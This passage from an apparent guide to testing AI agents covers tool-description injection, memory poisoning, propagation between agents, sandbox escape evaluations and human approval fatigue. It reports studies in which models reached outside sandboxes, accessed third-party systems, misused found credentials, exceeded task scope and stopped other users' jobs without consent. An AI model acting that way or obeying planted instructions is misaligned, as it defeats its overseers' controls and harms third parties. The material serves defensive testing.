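Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into four parts: the data it may access, what it may infer, the tools it may use and the actions it may take. In their terms, ordinary access control covers only the data, and "action control" has to cover the rest at the moment of action. These are their own working terms, not an established standard, but the distinction is useful for a refund tool. A list of accounts and tools can show that an assistant may use the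 tool without showing whether it may refund £40 or £4,000.

Permissions that are each reasonable can be dangerous together. In Willison's general explanation of EchoLeak, data theft becomes possible when a system combines access to private data, exposure to text from attackers and a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The kettle company's assistant has all three if it can also send replies, and the clerk can justify each one. The company could remove one of them for part of the work, for example by letting the assistant draft replies but not send them.

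### Tool servers and the Model Context Protocol

Many agents also use tools that another organisation wrote or runs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in November 2024, gives harnesses a common way to connect to these tools. A program called a tool server sends the harness a list of its tools, with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The harness normally puts these descriptions into the model's input so that the model can choose a tool.

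A tool description is untrusted text, like a customer's email, and it reaches the model before any customer has written. A hostile instruction in the description can influence the agent even if the agent never calls that tool. The tester needs to read the full text that the model receives, which may be longer than the summary an employee saw when approving the connection. The tester can then run the same tasks with and without the server that provides the tool, to see whether its descriptions change what the agent does with other tools.

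Descriptions can also be inaccurate. The protocol lets a server label a tool as read-only, but its specification requires harnesses to distrust such labels unless they trust the server. A tool labeled read-only can still write data. To find out what the tool does, a tester has to run it in a sandbox and record which files it changes and which addresses it contacts. The tester has to check the tool's results separately.

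Suppose the kettle company connects its assistant to a delivery firm's parcel-tracking server. On the day of the test, the server has one tool, which takes a parcel number and returns a delivery date. The server can change its list of tools later, so the tester should check whether the harness detects new or altered descriptions and requires approval again. The tester should also check what data the assistant sends. The tool needs only a parcel number, so if the assistant includes the customer's name, address and complaint, the delivery firm receives personal data it doesn't need.

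Some servers also hold their own credentials. For example, a server that connects to the company's mailbox may have access to all of its mail, even though the harness restricts the assistant to one folder. If the server accepts any request the harness forwards, it becomes a second confused deputy, and a tester who checked only the assistant's account would miss it.

Set-up attacks succeeded in the experiments by Bai and colleagues. Those attacks used configuration guides rather than tool descriptions, but their success suggests that tool descriptions deserve as much attention as incoming mail.

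### Declared access and actual access

An agent's declared access is what its instructions, settings or documentation say it can reach. Its actual access depends on network settings, account roles and old credentials that nobody removed. Different people often manage the two, and an error in either can go unnoticed until the agent tries to use that access.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which this gap had serious consequences. Claude models were taking hacking tests built by an outside partner. They had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. The models gained unauthorised access to real systems belonging to third parties.

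Anthropic found three of these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth was in transcripts from runs that also had internet access but that the scan had missed. The company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, with Claude reviewing the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case of similar or worse severity. Trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment before the tests began would probably have revealed the internet connection.

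Smaller gaps seem to be more common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, but none of these compromised systems outside the sandbox. The company has moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation and now asks unreleased models to try to escape, so that it can fix the weaknesses they find. Sandbox software can also have flaws. Anthropic disclosed that its model Mythos 5.1 exploited a vulnerability to read files outside its environment during a partner's test, an incident the company rated low severity.

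A tester measures actual access by trying everything the declaration rules out, from the agent's position and with the agent's credentials. The tester should also try what the declaration allows. If the assistant's instructions say it can look up orders but its account can't open the order database, the assistant may look for another way to reach the data.

### What models do when the sandbox is weak

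Checking permissions shows what an agent could reach, but not whether it would try. Anthropic has tested this in deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in an evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios, Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. The rates for two other recent models, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, were 3.3% and 5.1%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that Mythos 5.2 is the version of Anthropic's newest model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity and biology work.

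Anthropic published a second test, Siren, on November 24, 2026. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave models routine tasks and placed something outside the sandbox that would help finish them, such as a credential, a file or an imitation internet service. Siren has 26 weakened environments and over 1,700 scenarios, some of which add pressure, such as a deadline. No scenario tells the model that it may leave the sandbox. The Chinese reporter 杨 (2026) notes in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* that the weakened sandboxes run inside a stronger one, which protects real systems.

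Siren's results depend heavily on what the tester counts. Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 models reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. They misused what they found in only 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 25.8% and 12.7% for the older models, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Misuse here means using the material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. A bank that forbids its agent to leave the sandbox at all would care about the 21% to 32%.

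In five of the six models, the rate of reaching outside fell by 23 to 26 percentage points when the testers removed text that gave the model broad authority over its machine or told it to search thoroughly. Removing the deadlines and cost warnings changed the rate by at most 6 points. A deployer might give the agent broad authority or tell it to search thoroughly simply to make it more persistent. Such instructions can affect how much of the available access the agent uses, even though they don't change the account's permissions.

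Anthropic also tried three mitigations. Naming the type of sandbox and adding six explicit rules made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside the sandbox. A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox cut the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. The third, "auto mode", checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three, models reached outside in at most 3.7% of scenarios, and misuse fell to zero in five models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5.

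According to Faisal, Anthropic concludes that clear rules are more effective than any sandbox. The test can't support a claim that strong, because it used only deliberately weak sandboxes and didn't compare the rules with a sound one. 杨 reports that Anthropic is more cautious, saying that the mitigations don't replace correct configuration and repairs, and that the results don't represent rates in real use. The models also ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's products, so the figures are probably higher than a customer would see.

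The results could also be wrong in the other direction, since models may behave better when they recognise a test. In Anthropic's separate behavioural audits, internal signs that Mythos 5.2 thought it was in a test were linked to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour. The fall from 39% to 3.1% is too large to dismiss, but some of it could come from better recognition of tests. Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models do better in Siren, but suggests that training on boundaries may have helped.

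### Checking the refund tool

At the kettle company, the same path leads from a customer's message to a payment. The tester would use a copy of the refund service that can't pay out real money.

| Step | What the tester does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Text enters | Writes in as an ordinary customer, using messages, attachments and order notes | Customer text reaches the model with no sign of its origin, or through a field nobody had listed |
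| The model proposes a refund | Compares the order and amount with the clerk's request, over repeated runs | The proposal follows the customer's text where it conflicts with the clerk's request |
| The harness passes it on | Looks for routes to the refund service that avoid the approval screen | A request leaves the harness before the supervisor has seen it |
| The account authorises it | Sends requests directly, with missing, old and mismatched approval numbers | The service accepts any of them |
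| Money moves | Reads the payment ledger, then repeats a completed request | The wrong person receives money, or the right person receives it twice |

The company's current refund service would fail the authorisation test because it accepts old approval numbers. The service could fix this by storing the order, customer and amount with each approval number, and accepting each number only once. A model that followed a planted instruction could still propose a refund, but the service would pay it only if the supervisor had approved that exact refund.

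The risk also depends on which inputs the assistant can give the tool. If the assistant can supply a bank account number, an attacker could try to change it with planted text. If it can supply only an order number, the service can look up the price and refund the card used for the purchase. A dishonest customer might still get a refund for a working kettle, but could not get more than they had paid or take another customer's money.

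That protection depends on the assistant's other permissions. If its account can also edit customer records, including the stored card, an attacker could try to get the assistant to change the card before issuing the refund. Each step might look like normal work. The refund tool would pass every test in the table when tested alone, so the tester also has to test it together with the permission to edit records.

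## Testing memory and coordination between agents

A tester can check every step of a refund that starts and finishes in one session. But the kettle company's assistant keeps notes between sessions, so a message it reads on Monday can affect a different customer's refund on Friday. If the company later splits the work between a mail agent and a refund agent, errors can also pass from one agent to the other. A test of one agent in one session can miss both problems.

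### From a note to an action

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) describes two common designs for deciding what an assistant remembers from a conversation. In one, the model writes a note by calling a memory tool. In the other, a separate program reads the conversation and extracts whatever seems worth keeping, and it may change the wording.

The note then stays in storage until a later request arrives, when the harness retrieves stored notes and adds them to the model's input. Some products add every note, while others add only the notes closest in meaning to the request or use a second model to choose. The model may then act on a note or ignore it.

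In memory poisoning, an attacker gets a false or hostile record into an agent's stored memory. The record may persuade the agent more than a hostile email would, because it no longer looks like a stranger wrote it. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an imported note that tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in expense summaries. The agent saves this as a standing rule, which remains after the original note is gone. When a user asks for a routine summary in a new session, the agent names the wrong company.

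### Why one session is not enough

Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the memory cycle with two equations. Before session t, the agent retrieves

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ is the user's request, Mₜ₋₁ is the memory left by the previous session, and ρ is the retrieval method. After the session, the system updates its memory:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

where τₜ is everything that happened in the session and U is the writing method. Retrieval uses only what was in memory before the session began. Text planted in session t therefore can't come back through memory until session t + 1, and if the tester wipes the memory after each task, it never comes back.

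AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks and 629 security tests, measures attacks within a single task. *Bad Memory* (2026) points out that neither AgentDojo nor a list of agent risks from OWASP, a software security organisation, provides a method for testing across sessions, although the OWASP list includes memory poisoning. The paper compares attacks within one session to "reflected" attacks in web security, in which malicious content affects one visit to a website, and attacks across sessions to "stored" attacks, in which the website saves the content and shows it to later visitors.

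Yang and colleagues joined AgentDojo's tasks into sequences of 3 to 35 sessions. The attacker could add text to one tool result in the first session and had no further contact with the agent. The table shows the results for GPT-5.6-Luna with five memory systems, each tested against attacks that another model had tuned for it.

| Memory system | Attack succeeded in the first session | Later tasks affected | Runs with at least one later task affected |
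|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | 4.3% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 25.8% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | 9.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | 24.7% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

A tester who stopped after Graphiti's first session would have recorded an attack success rate of 4.3% and missed the later failures in 30% of runs. In the last column, the attack had several chances per run, so the share of later tasks on which it succeeded is the fairer comparison with the first session. That share was higher than the first-session rate in all five systems, but only when the attack text was tuned. With untuned text, the attack succeeded more often in the first session in every system.

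### What the attacker needs

The early studies gave the attacker a lot of access. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that the attacker could add records directly to an agent's memory or knowledge base, and that the user's request would contain a trigger phrase chosen by the attacker. With less than 0.1% of the records poisoned, the agents retrieved malicious records 82% of the time, and 63% of attacks succeeded from start to finish. Chen and colleagues defend the first assumption by noting that some agents rely on unverified sources, such as Wikipedia pages an attacker could edit, but this doesn't explain how the trigger would get into somebody else's request.

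Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, dropped both assumptions. Their attack, MINJA, needs only ordinary user access. The attacker asks questions that lead the agent to store misleading examples, and the agent later retrieves them for another user. A medical agent might then answer a question about one patient with another patient's data. On average, Dong and colleagues got malicious records into memory in 98.2% of attempts, and the attack succeeded in 76.8%. However, MINJA requires all users to share one memory, which Dong and colleagues describe as a common design.

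The memory poisoning attack also works much less well when the memory already contains ordinary records. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) repeated the attack on a medical agent running on GPT-4o-mini. It succeeded 62% of the time with an empty memory, but less than 7% with six ordinary records in place, two of them about the targeted patient. The rate rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten records per request instead of three. The test was small, with one pair of patients and models that were already old, but it suggests that testers should fill an agent's memory with records of normal work before they attack it.

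*MemSecBench* (2026) finds that most earlier tests simulate or leave out at least one step between planting a record in an agent's memory and the record's later effect. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) criticises an earlier attack through web pages because it required the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, so removing duplicates would have stopped it.

In the newer studies, the attacker only has to get the agent to read something. Pulipaka and colleagues hid instructions in documents to make assistants remember false information about their users. When the model controlled its own memory tool, GPT-5.5 stored false preferences and beliefs in 99.8% of attempts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 64.2%. Sonnet 4.6 stored records meant to change an agent's actions in only 6.5% of attempts.

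In the tests of agents' actions, the system retrieved the false record for 94% to 98% of later requests related to it, but only 13% to 18% of unrelated ones. The full attack succeeded in 3% to 66% of cases with related requests, depending on the model, and in at most 5% with unrelated ones. A tester who plants a false record about refunds and then asks the kettle company's assistant about opening hours will probably see nothing wrong.

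Pulipaka and colleagues also tried 25 attacks on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude, and each product stored the false memory in 24 cases. They had picked attacks that had already succeeded in their experiments, so the result confirms that the failure occurs in real products but doesn't show how often it does.

Wang and colleagues tested two agent products, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with two models. They planted a rule in external content, removed the content, and gave the agent a legitimate task in a new session. The agents followed the planted rule in 59% to 76% of runs. These rates include only runs in which the agent had stored the rule. The first task also explicitly asked the agent to adopt a workflow convention, which a real attacker can't count on.

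In the most realistic test of a well-used memory, Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations and then ran tasks from several fields. The attack weakened in every system, and with Letta it never affected a later task. With Memora, it affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but at least one task went wrong in 45% of runs. An attack that affects few tasks can still do damage when an agent works through many tasks a day.

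### Finding and removing a planted record

An agent with a poisoned memory may seem to work normally. Wang and colleagues tested four configurations. On average, in 56% of the runs in which the agent had stored the planted rule, it followed the rule, completed its task and showed no anomalous behavior. At the kettle company, a tester would therefore have to check who received the refund, because a correctly completed form could hide the problem.

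Inspecting the memory helps but can miss attacks. When Wang and colleagues put the instruction in a web page's image, the agent made the attacker's choice in six runs where inspection had found no planted rule. A few of these may have been chance, since the agent made the same choice in 2.5% of runs with a clean image. Testers need such clean runs to know how often the agent would make that choice without an attack.

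Deleting the original record may not be enough either. If an agent acts on a planted record, the memory system may save that action as a new record. In the tuned attacks, about 63% of the later sessions in which A-MEM retrieved planted content included a record that the system had created or altered after the first session. The company would have to find these records too, then repeat the later task to check that the repair had worked.

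Defences against memory poisoning have had mixed results. Pulipaka and colleagues added carefully tuned instructions telling the model not to form memories from outside content, which cut the rate at which Kimi-K2.6 stored false preferences and beliefs to 6.2%. When they let the attack adapt to the defence, the rate rose to 64.6%. Sunil and colleagues used a filter that gave each proposed memory record a trust score. With GPT-4o-mini, the filter rejected all 23 records, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 records with a perfect score, 54 of which were malicious.

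Removing the risk may be impossible without making memory less useful. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that storing and retrieving records aggressively improves an agent's performance on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunities. Testers should therefore measure how well the agent remembers legitimate information both before and after they add a defence.

### When one agent's output becomes another's instruction

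Memory carries text between sessions, and orchestration carries it between agents. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) uses a harness that gives each agent a queue of tasks and messages. When one agent sends a message, the harness puts it in the recipient's queue, adds it to the recipient's input and runs the model. The recipient may then call a tool or write to a third agent.

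The recipient may have no reliable way to tell where the information came from. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) includes a setting in which messages from other agents arrived as user messages. At the kettle company, a customer might falsely tell the mail agent that the supervisor has approved a refund, and the mail agent might pass this on as fact. The refund agent would receive the claim from an agent it normally relies on, without seeing the customer's email. A refund service that checks the approval itself would still reject the payment, but many requests between agents are not checked in this way.

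Errors can spread this way without an attacker. In the same setting, where personal assistants arranged group orders and bookings, 58% of team runs with Claude Opus 5 and 53% with Claude Sonnet 5 included claims about people that the agents' information did not support. Opus 5 identified these claims, including those made by its own teams, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its results against human judgements. Agents can also exchange messages through any storage they share, as agents at OpenAI have done.

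*MemPoison* (2026) measured attacks that pass between agents through memory. Without defences, a poisoned record moved the response towards the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases across ten agents. Records from another agent or a tool did this consistently more often than records from user input. The test covered a single transfer through memory, so it doesn't measure how far an attack would travel through a larger team. Sunil and colleagues cite earlier research in which malicious instructions spread from model to model through ordinary messages.

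If the kettle company tested the refund agent alone, the tester would probably type clear requests, as a trusted clerk would. The test would leave out the messages the mail agent writes after reading misleading or hostile mail. To include them, the tester has to start with the customer's email and run both agents.

### Diffusion of responsibility

A team can also fail when every message is accurate and every agent does its assigned work. In psychology, diffusion of responsibility means that people are less likely to act when others could act instead. Srinivasan and colleagues tested whether something similar happens in teams of AI agents.

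In the main experiment, a single agent or a team had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had one manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both targets on the test data, so the agents had to choose how far to favour safety over cost.

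Programs built by teams of Mythos Preview agents caught a much smaller share of sepsis cases than programs built by a single Mythos Preview agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on this task, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's good performance alone is therefore weak evidence of how a team of its copies will behave, and a team that does well on one task may not do well on another.

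Srinivasan and colleagues then used an AI model to look for three behaviours in each run's transcripts: testing the finished program, noticing harm to patients and trying to fix that harm. Agents in teams did all three less often. On average, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but the gap fell to 4 points after adjusting for the three behaviours. The evidence was weaker for the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The labelling model also had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for each one.

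The table shows the remedies they tried.

| Remedy | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | All nine agents could post in a shared channel | Partial improvement for two models on the sepsis task, but unreliable overall |
| Review | Coders, separate reviewers or the manager had to approve each part | Unreliable, even when the instructions told reviewers to look for safety problems |
| Responsibility for everyone | Instructions made every coder responsible for the safety of the whole system | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
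| Reporting to the manager | Coders had to report safety concerns, and the manager decided what to do | Did not close the gap on the sepsis task |
| Safety document | The manager wrote safety requirements for the whole system before dividing the work | Modest and inconsistent improvement |
| Safety lead | One coder had to ensure that the whole system was safe and could change any file | Helped several models, but unevenly |
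| Safety document and safety lead | Both of the above | The most reliable remedy |

Even with both the safety lead and the document, Opus 4.6 teams were 8 points behind a single agent on the news task. The safety lead made it more likely that an agent would test the program and fix problems, while the document seemed to make the agents more cautious without leading them to test more.

The study used only Claude models. It treats the single agent's choice between two conflicting goals as the standard, but a hospital might prefer a different balance. The coders' reluctance to go beyond their assigned work is often desirable, since an agent that changes other people's files without being asked can cause damage. But the kettle company could have the same problem if the mail agent checks only the message and the refund agent checks only the amount. Each agent could pass its own test while neither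 checks whether the customer sent back the kettle.

### Separate agents, shared resources

The agents in *Aligning AI Teams* all worked towards the same goals. Paliskara and colleagues studied agents that work for different people but share a limited resource. They compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator serving everyone, using 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models.

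In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. An Opus 5 coordinator achieved 64% of the best possible result. Separate Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could send each other messages and 7% when they couldn't. Agents also became less active in larger teams. With Sonnet 5, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

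Some agents also interfered with each other. The GPT and Qwen agents stopped or reduced other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model, while Opus 5 never did. A tester who gave one agent the whole budget could not have seen this, because there would have been no other users' jobs to stop.

In a second setting, agents booked urgent patients into a full clinic. When the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, the GPT-5.6-sol coordinator succeeded in 92.6% of cases and the team in 56.9%. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 teams failed to book a patient on time in these scenarios, one agent had all the relevant facts by the end of the run. Opus 5 agents succeeded more often without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), although they could still share information through patient notes.

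Group orders exposed a fault in message timing. When one user made a particular request, such as ordering only a side dish, the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the team did. In 94% to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, the agent that placed the order or booking already had the request or was sent it by another agent. But the request was in that agent's input in time in only 47% to 67% of runs. Testing that agent alone with the request already in its input would have missed the fault.

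The remedy that worked depended on the setting. For the computing budget, adding a lead agent told to rank jobs by value made teams of four and eight do better than the coordinator. For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 runs, and 47% succeeded when only a lead could place the order, compared with 46% without that rule. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised the success rate to 73%. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the coordinator's 84.3%.

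The coordinator has the advantage of seeing every user's request, which won't be possible when the users belong to different companies. Paliskara and colleagues also warn that a shared workspace may not have a team lead. Their comparison still helps a tester separate the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of coordinating.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) isolates the effect of grouping more directly. Groups of nine agents chose between services with limited capacity, and each agent's prompt included a number. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, and in the other they received different numbers. Both conditions used the same full set of prompts and differed only in how the prompts were grouped. Two of the models, Sol and Gemini, chose each service at nearly the same rate in both conditions,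 but the groups with different numbers wasted less capacity. A tester who gave the same prompts to one agent at a time would have seen almost no difference between the conditions.

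## Testing the people in the workflow

A test of the kettle company's refund service can confirm that every payment has a matching approval, but not that the supervisor read the request before clicking "approve". The table lists four jobs that people do around an agent. In a small company, one person may do all four.

| Person | What arrives | What they decide | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | A task to get done, then the agent's replies | What to ask for and which limits to state | Leaves out a limit that seemed obvious |
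| Approver | A request to allow one action | Whether to allow it | Doesn't read it, or can't see the harm from what the screen shows |
| Operator | Alerts, logs and finished work | Whether anything needs a closer look | Accepts work that looks right, or overlooks an alert |
| Responder | An early, incomplete report of trouble | Whether to stop the agent | Waits too long, or stops the agent but leaves its credentials active |

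Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that much of their oversight happens before the agent starts. The developers set limits and planned the task with the agent, then watched it run and reviewed the result.

### Well-meaning users

An honest request can cause harm if it leaves something out. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 maintenance tasks, such as restarting services and deleting old files. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old files from a range of work tickets but didn't say whose. The agent tried to delete another user's files as well.

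When the request named its target, the agents tried to go beyond the permitted scope in at most 3% of cases. With the vaguest wording, this rose to 31% for Claude Code and Qwen Code and 75% for Codex. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent's tools had returned. After the researchers added a sentence stating the limits, the agents proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 reruns. A tester at the kettle company should therefore use requests that clerks have typed, because the tester's own will probably be too clear.

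Ordinary users also approve things they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands, with no attacker involved. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The group that had to allow or deny every action approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision.

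Some of those approvals may not have been mistakes. In that group, 88% allowed a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome, while 35% let the assistant read private messages. Before running a similar test, a company should decide which unrequested actions it would object to.

A second group wrote standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the group that decided every action. Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. Participants reported a strong sense of control under every design, so a satisfaction survey would not have revealed the problem.

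### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue means that people who see many permission prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of prompts. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the actions they review are harmless. If one refund in a hundred is wrong, a perfect supervisor approves 99% and a supervisor who reads nothing approves 100%. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work, which is better evidence of how carefully people review, though they may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

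To measure attention, a red team has to plant a request that the approver should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through a coding session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain this drop, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start.

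The result calls for caution because the testers had little at stake, since they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was using it to defend a change to its product. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), which covers studies of other AI tools, found much weaker evidence of over-reliance on AI when experts did tasks from their real work than when paid online workers judged unfamiliar cases. A supervisor responsible for the company's money might therefore do better than 13.6%.

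According to Anthropic, users start 25% of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the permission prompt didn't explain what the command would do. Some reports involved both.

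Fewer approvals don't always mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. A tester who counts only approvals would miss those interruptions.

### When the approval step works but the approver can't judge

A technical test of an approval step checks that nothing runs without approval and that a refusal stops the action. A step can pass both checks even if the approver has no way to recognise a bad request.

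*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy full invoice records into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, but sending the file would break the user's rule because of what the agent put into it several steps earlier. An ordinary approval prompt shows only the last step.

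Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
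| The same facts, with the combined effect stated together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect added an estimated 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this further gain is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from a loss of 3.8 points to a gain of 19.7. Real approvers would probably do worse on all four screens, because few workplaces have a queue in which half the requests are unsafe.

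The kettle company could run a similar test by mixing wrong refunds into the supervisor's normal queue, using the test copy of the refund service. The tester would count the wrong refunds the supervisor caught and the genuine ones the supervisor refused, and compare these counts between the start and end of a shift. Some of the wrong refunds should be for kettles that the customer never returned. If the screen shows only an amount, a name and a reason, even a careful supervisor will approve these, so the company needs to change the screen.

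### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it properly. It matters most for the operator, who often sees the work after the agent has finished.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed six programming tasks with an agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied checks didn't detect. The instructions had warned that the checks covered only basic functions. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Time spent was a better guide than confidence to whether they had fixed the defect, since they spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't.

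Reviewers in real projects may also become less careful over time. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews of agent-written code by 400 reviewers. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in each reviewer's earlier reviews to 36.8% in their later ones. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of the reviewers' experience. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient toward all code. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, but they had no direct measure of code quality, so reviewers may have been right to relax if the agents had improved.

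People often miss attacks on an agent even when alerts interrupt them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people realistic tasks with agents that an attacker had already compromised. In one task, a hidden note in a CV changed a recruitment assistant's ranking of the candidates. Among people who saw a single warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything odd. Among those who were interrupted by alerts when the output looked suspicious, 25% did, and only 17.2% could correctly say what was wrong. People who saw the alerts but missed the attack often came away trusting the agent more. The paper reports inconsistent group sizes, which weakens the comparison between warnings, but detection was low under all of them. An operator test should therefore check what the operator concluded from an alert, as well as whether the alert appeared.

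### Fewer prompts, better screens and automatic review

Some developers accept that constant prompts don't work but argue that approval can still be useful if people have less to approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulated a reviewer who tires and found that sending more actions for approval can make the outcome less safe. The coding-tool company Cursor reports that only about 7% of chats in its automatic-review mode interrupt the user, which shows that prompts can become rarer but not that people answer them better.

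Yan's experiment tested this idea directly with a third group. A model handled the safer actions and left participants to review ten of the 18, including all seven unrequested ones. These participants approved 46.1% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw every prompt. The session was short, though, and fewer prompts might help more over a full working day.

The evidence on whether better displays help people oversee agents is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that people gave fewer unsafe approvals when they had more information. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display of an agent's steps increased people's confidence, especially when they were wrong.

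Automatic review has stronger support. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode, which uses a model to check each action, blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the human testers saw. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and allowed only six that they had blocked. Using both would have stopped 89.6%, so the human check added almost nothing in that test. Willison agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have gone through. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped a user's request. Anthropic wrote that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

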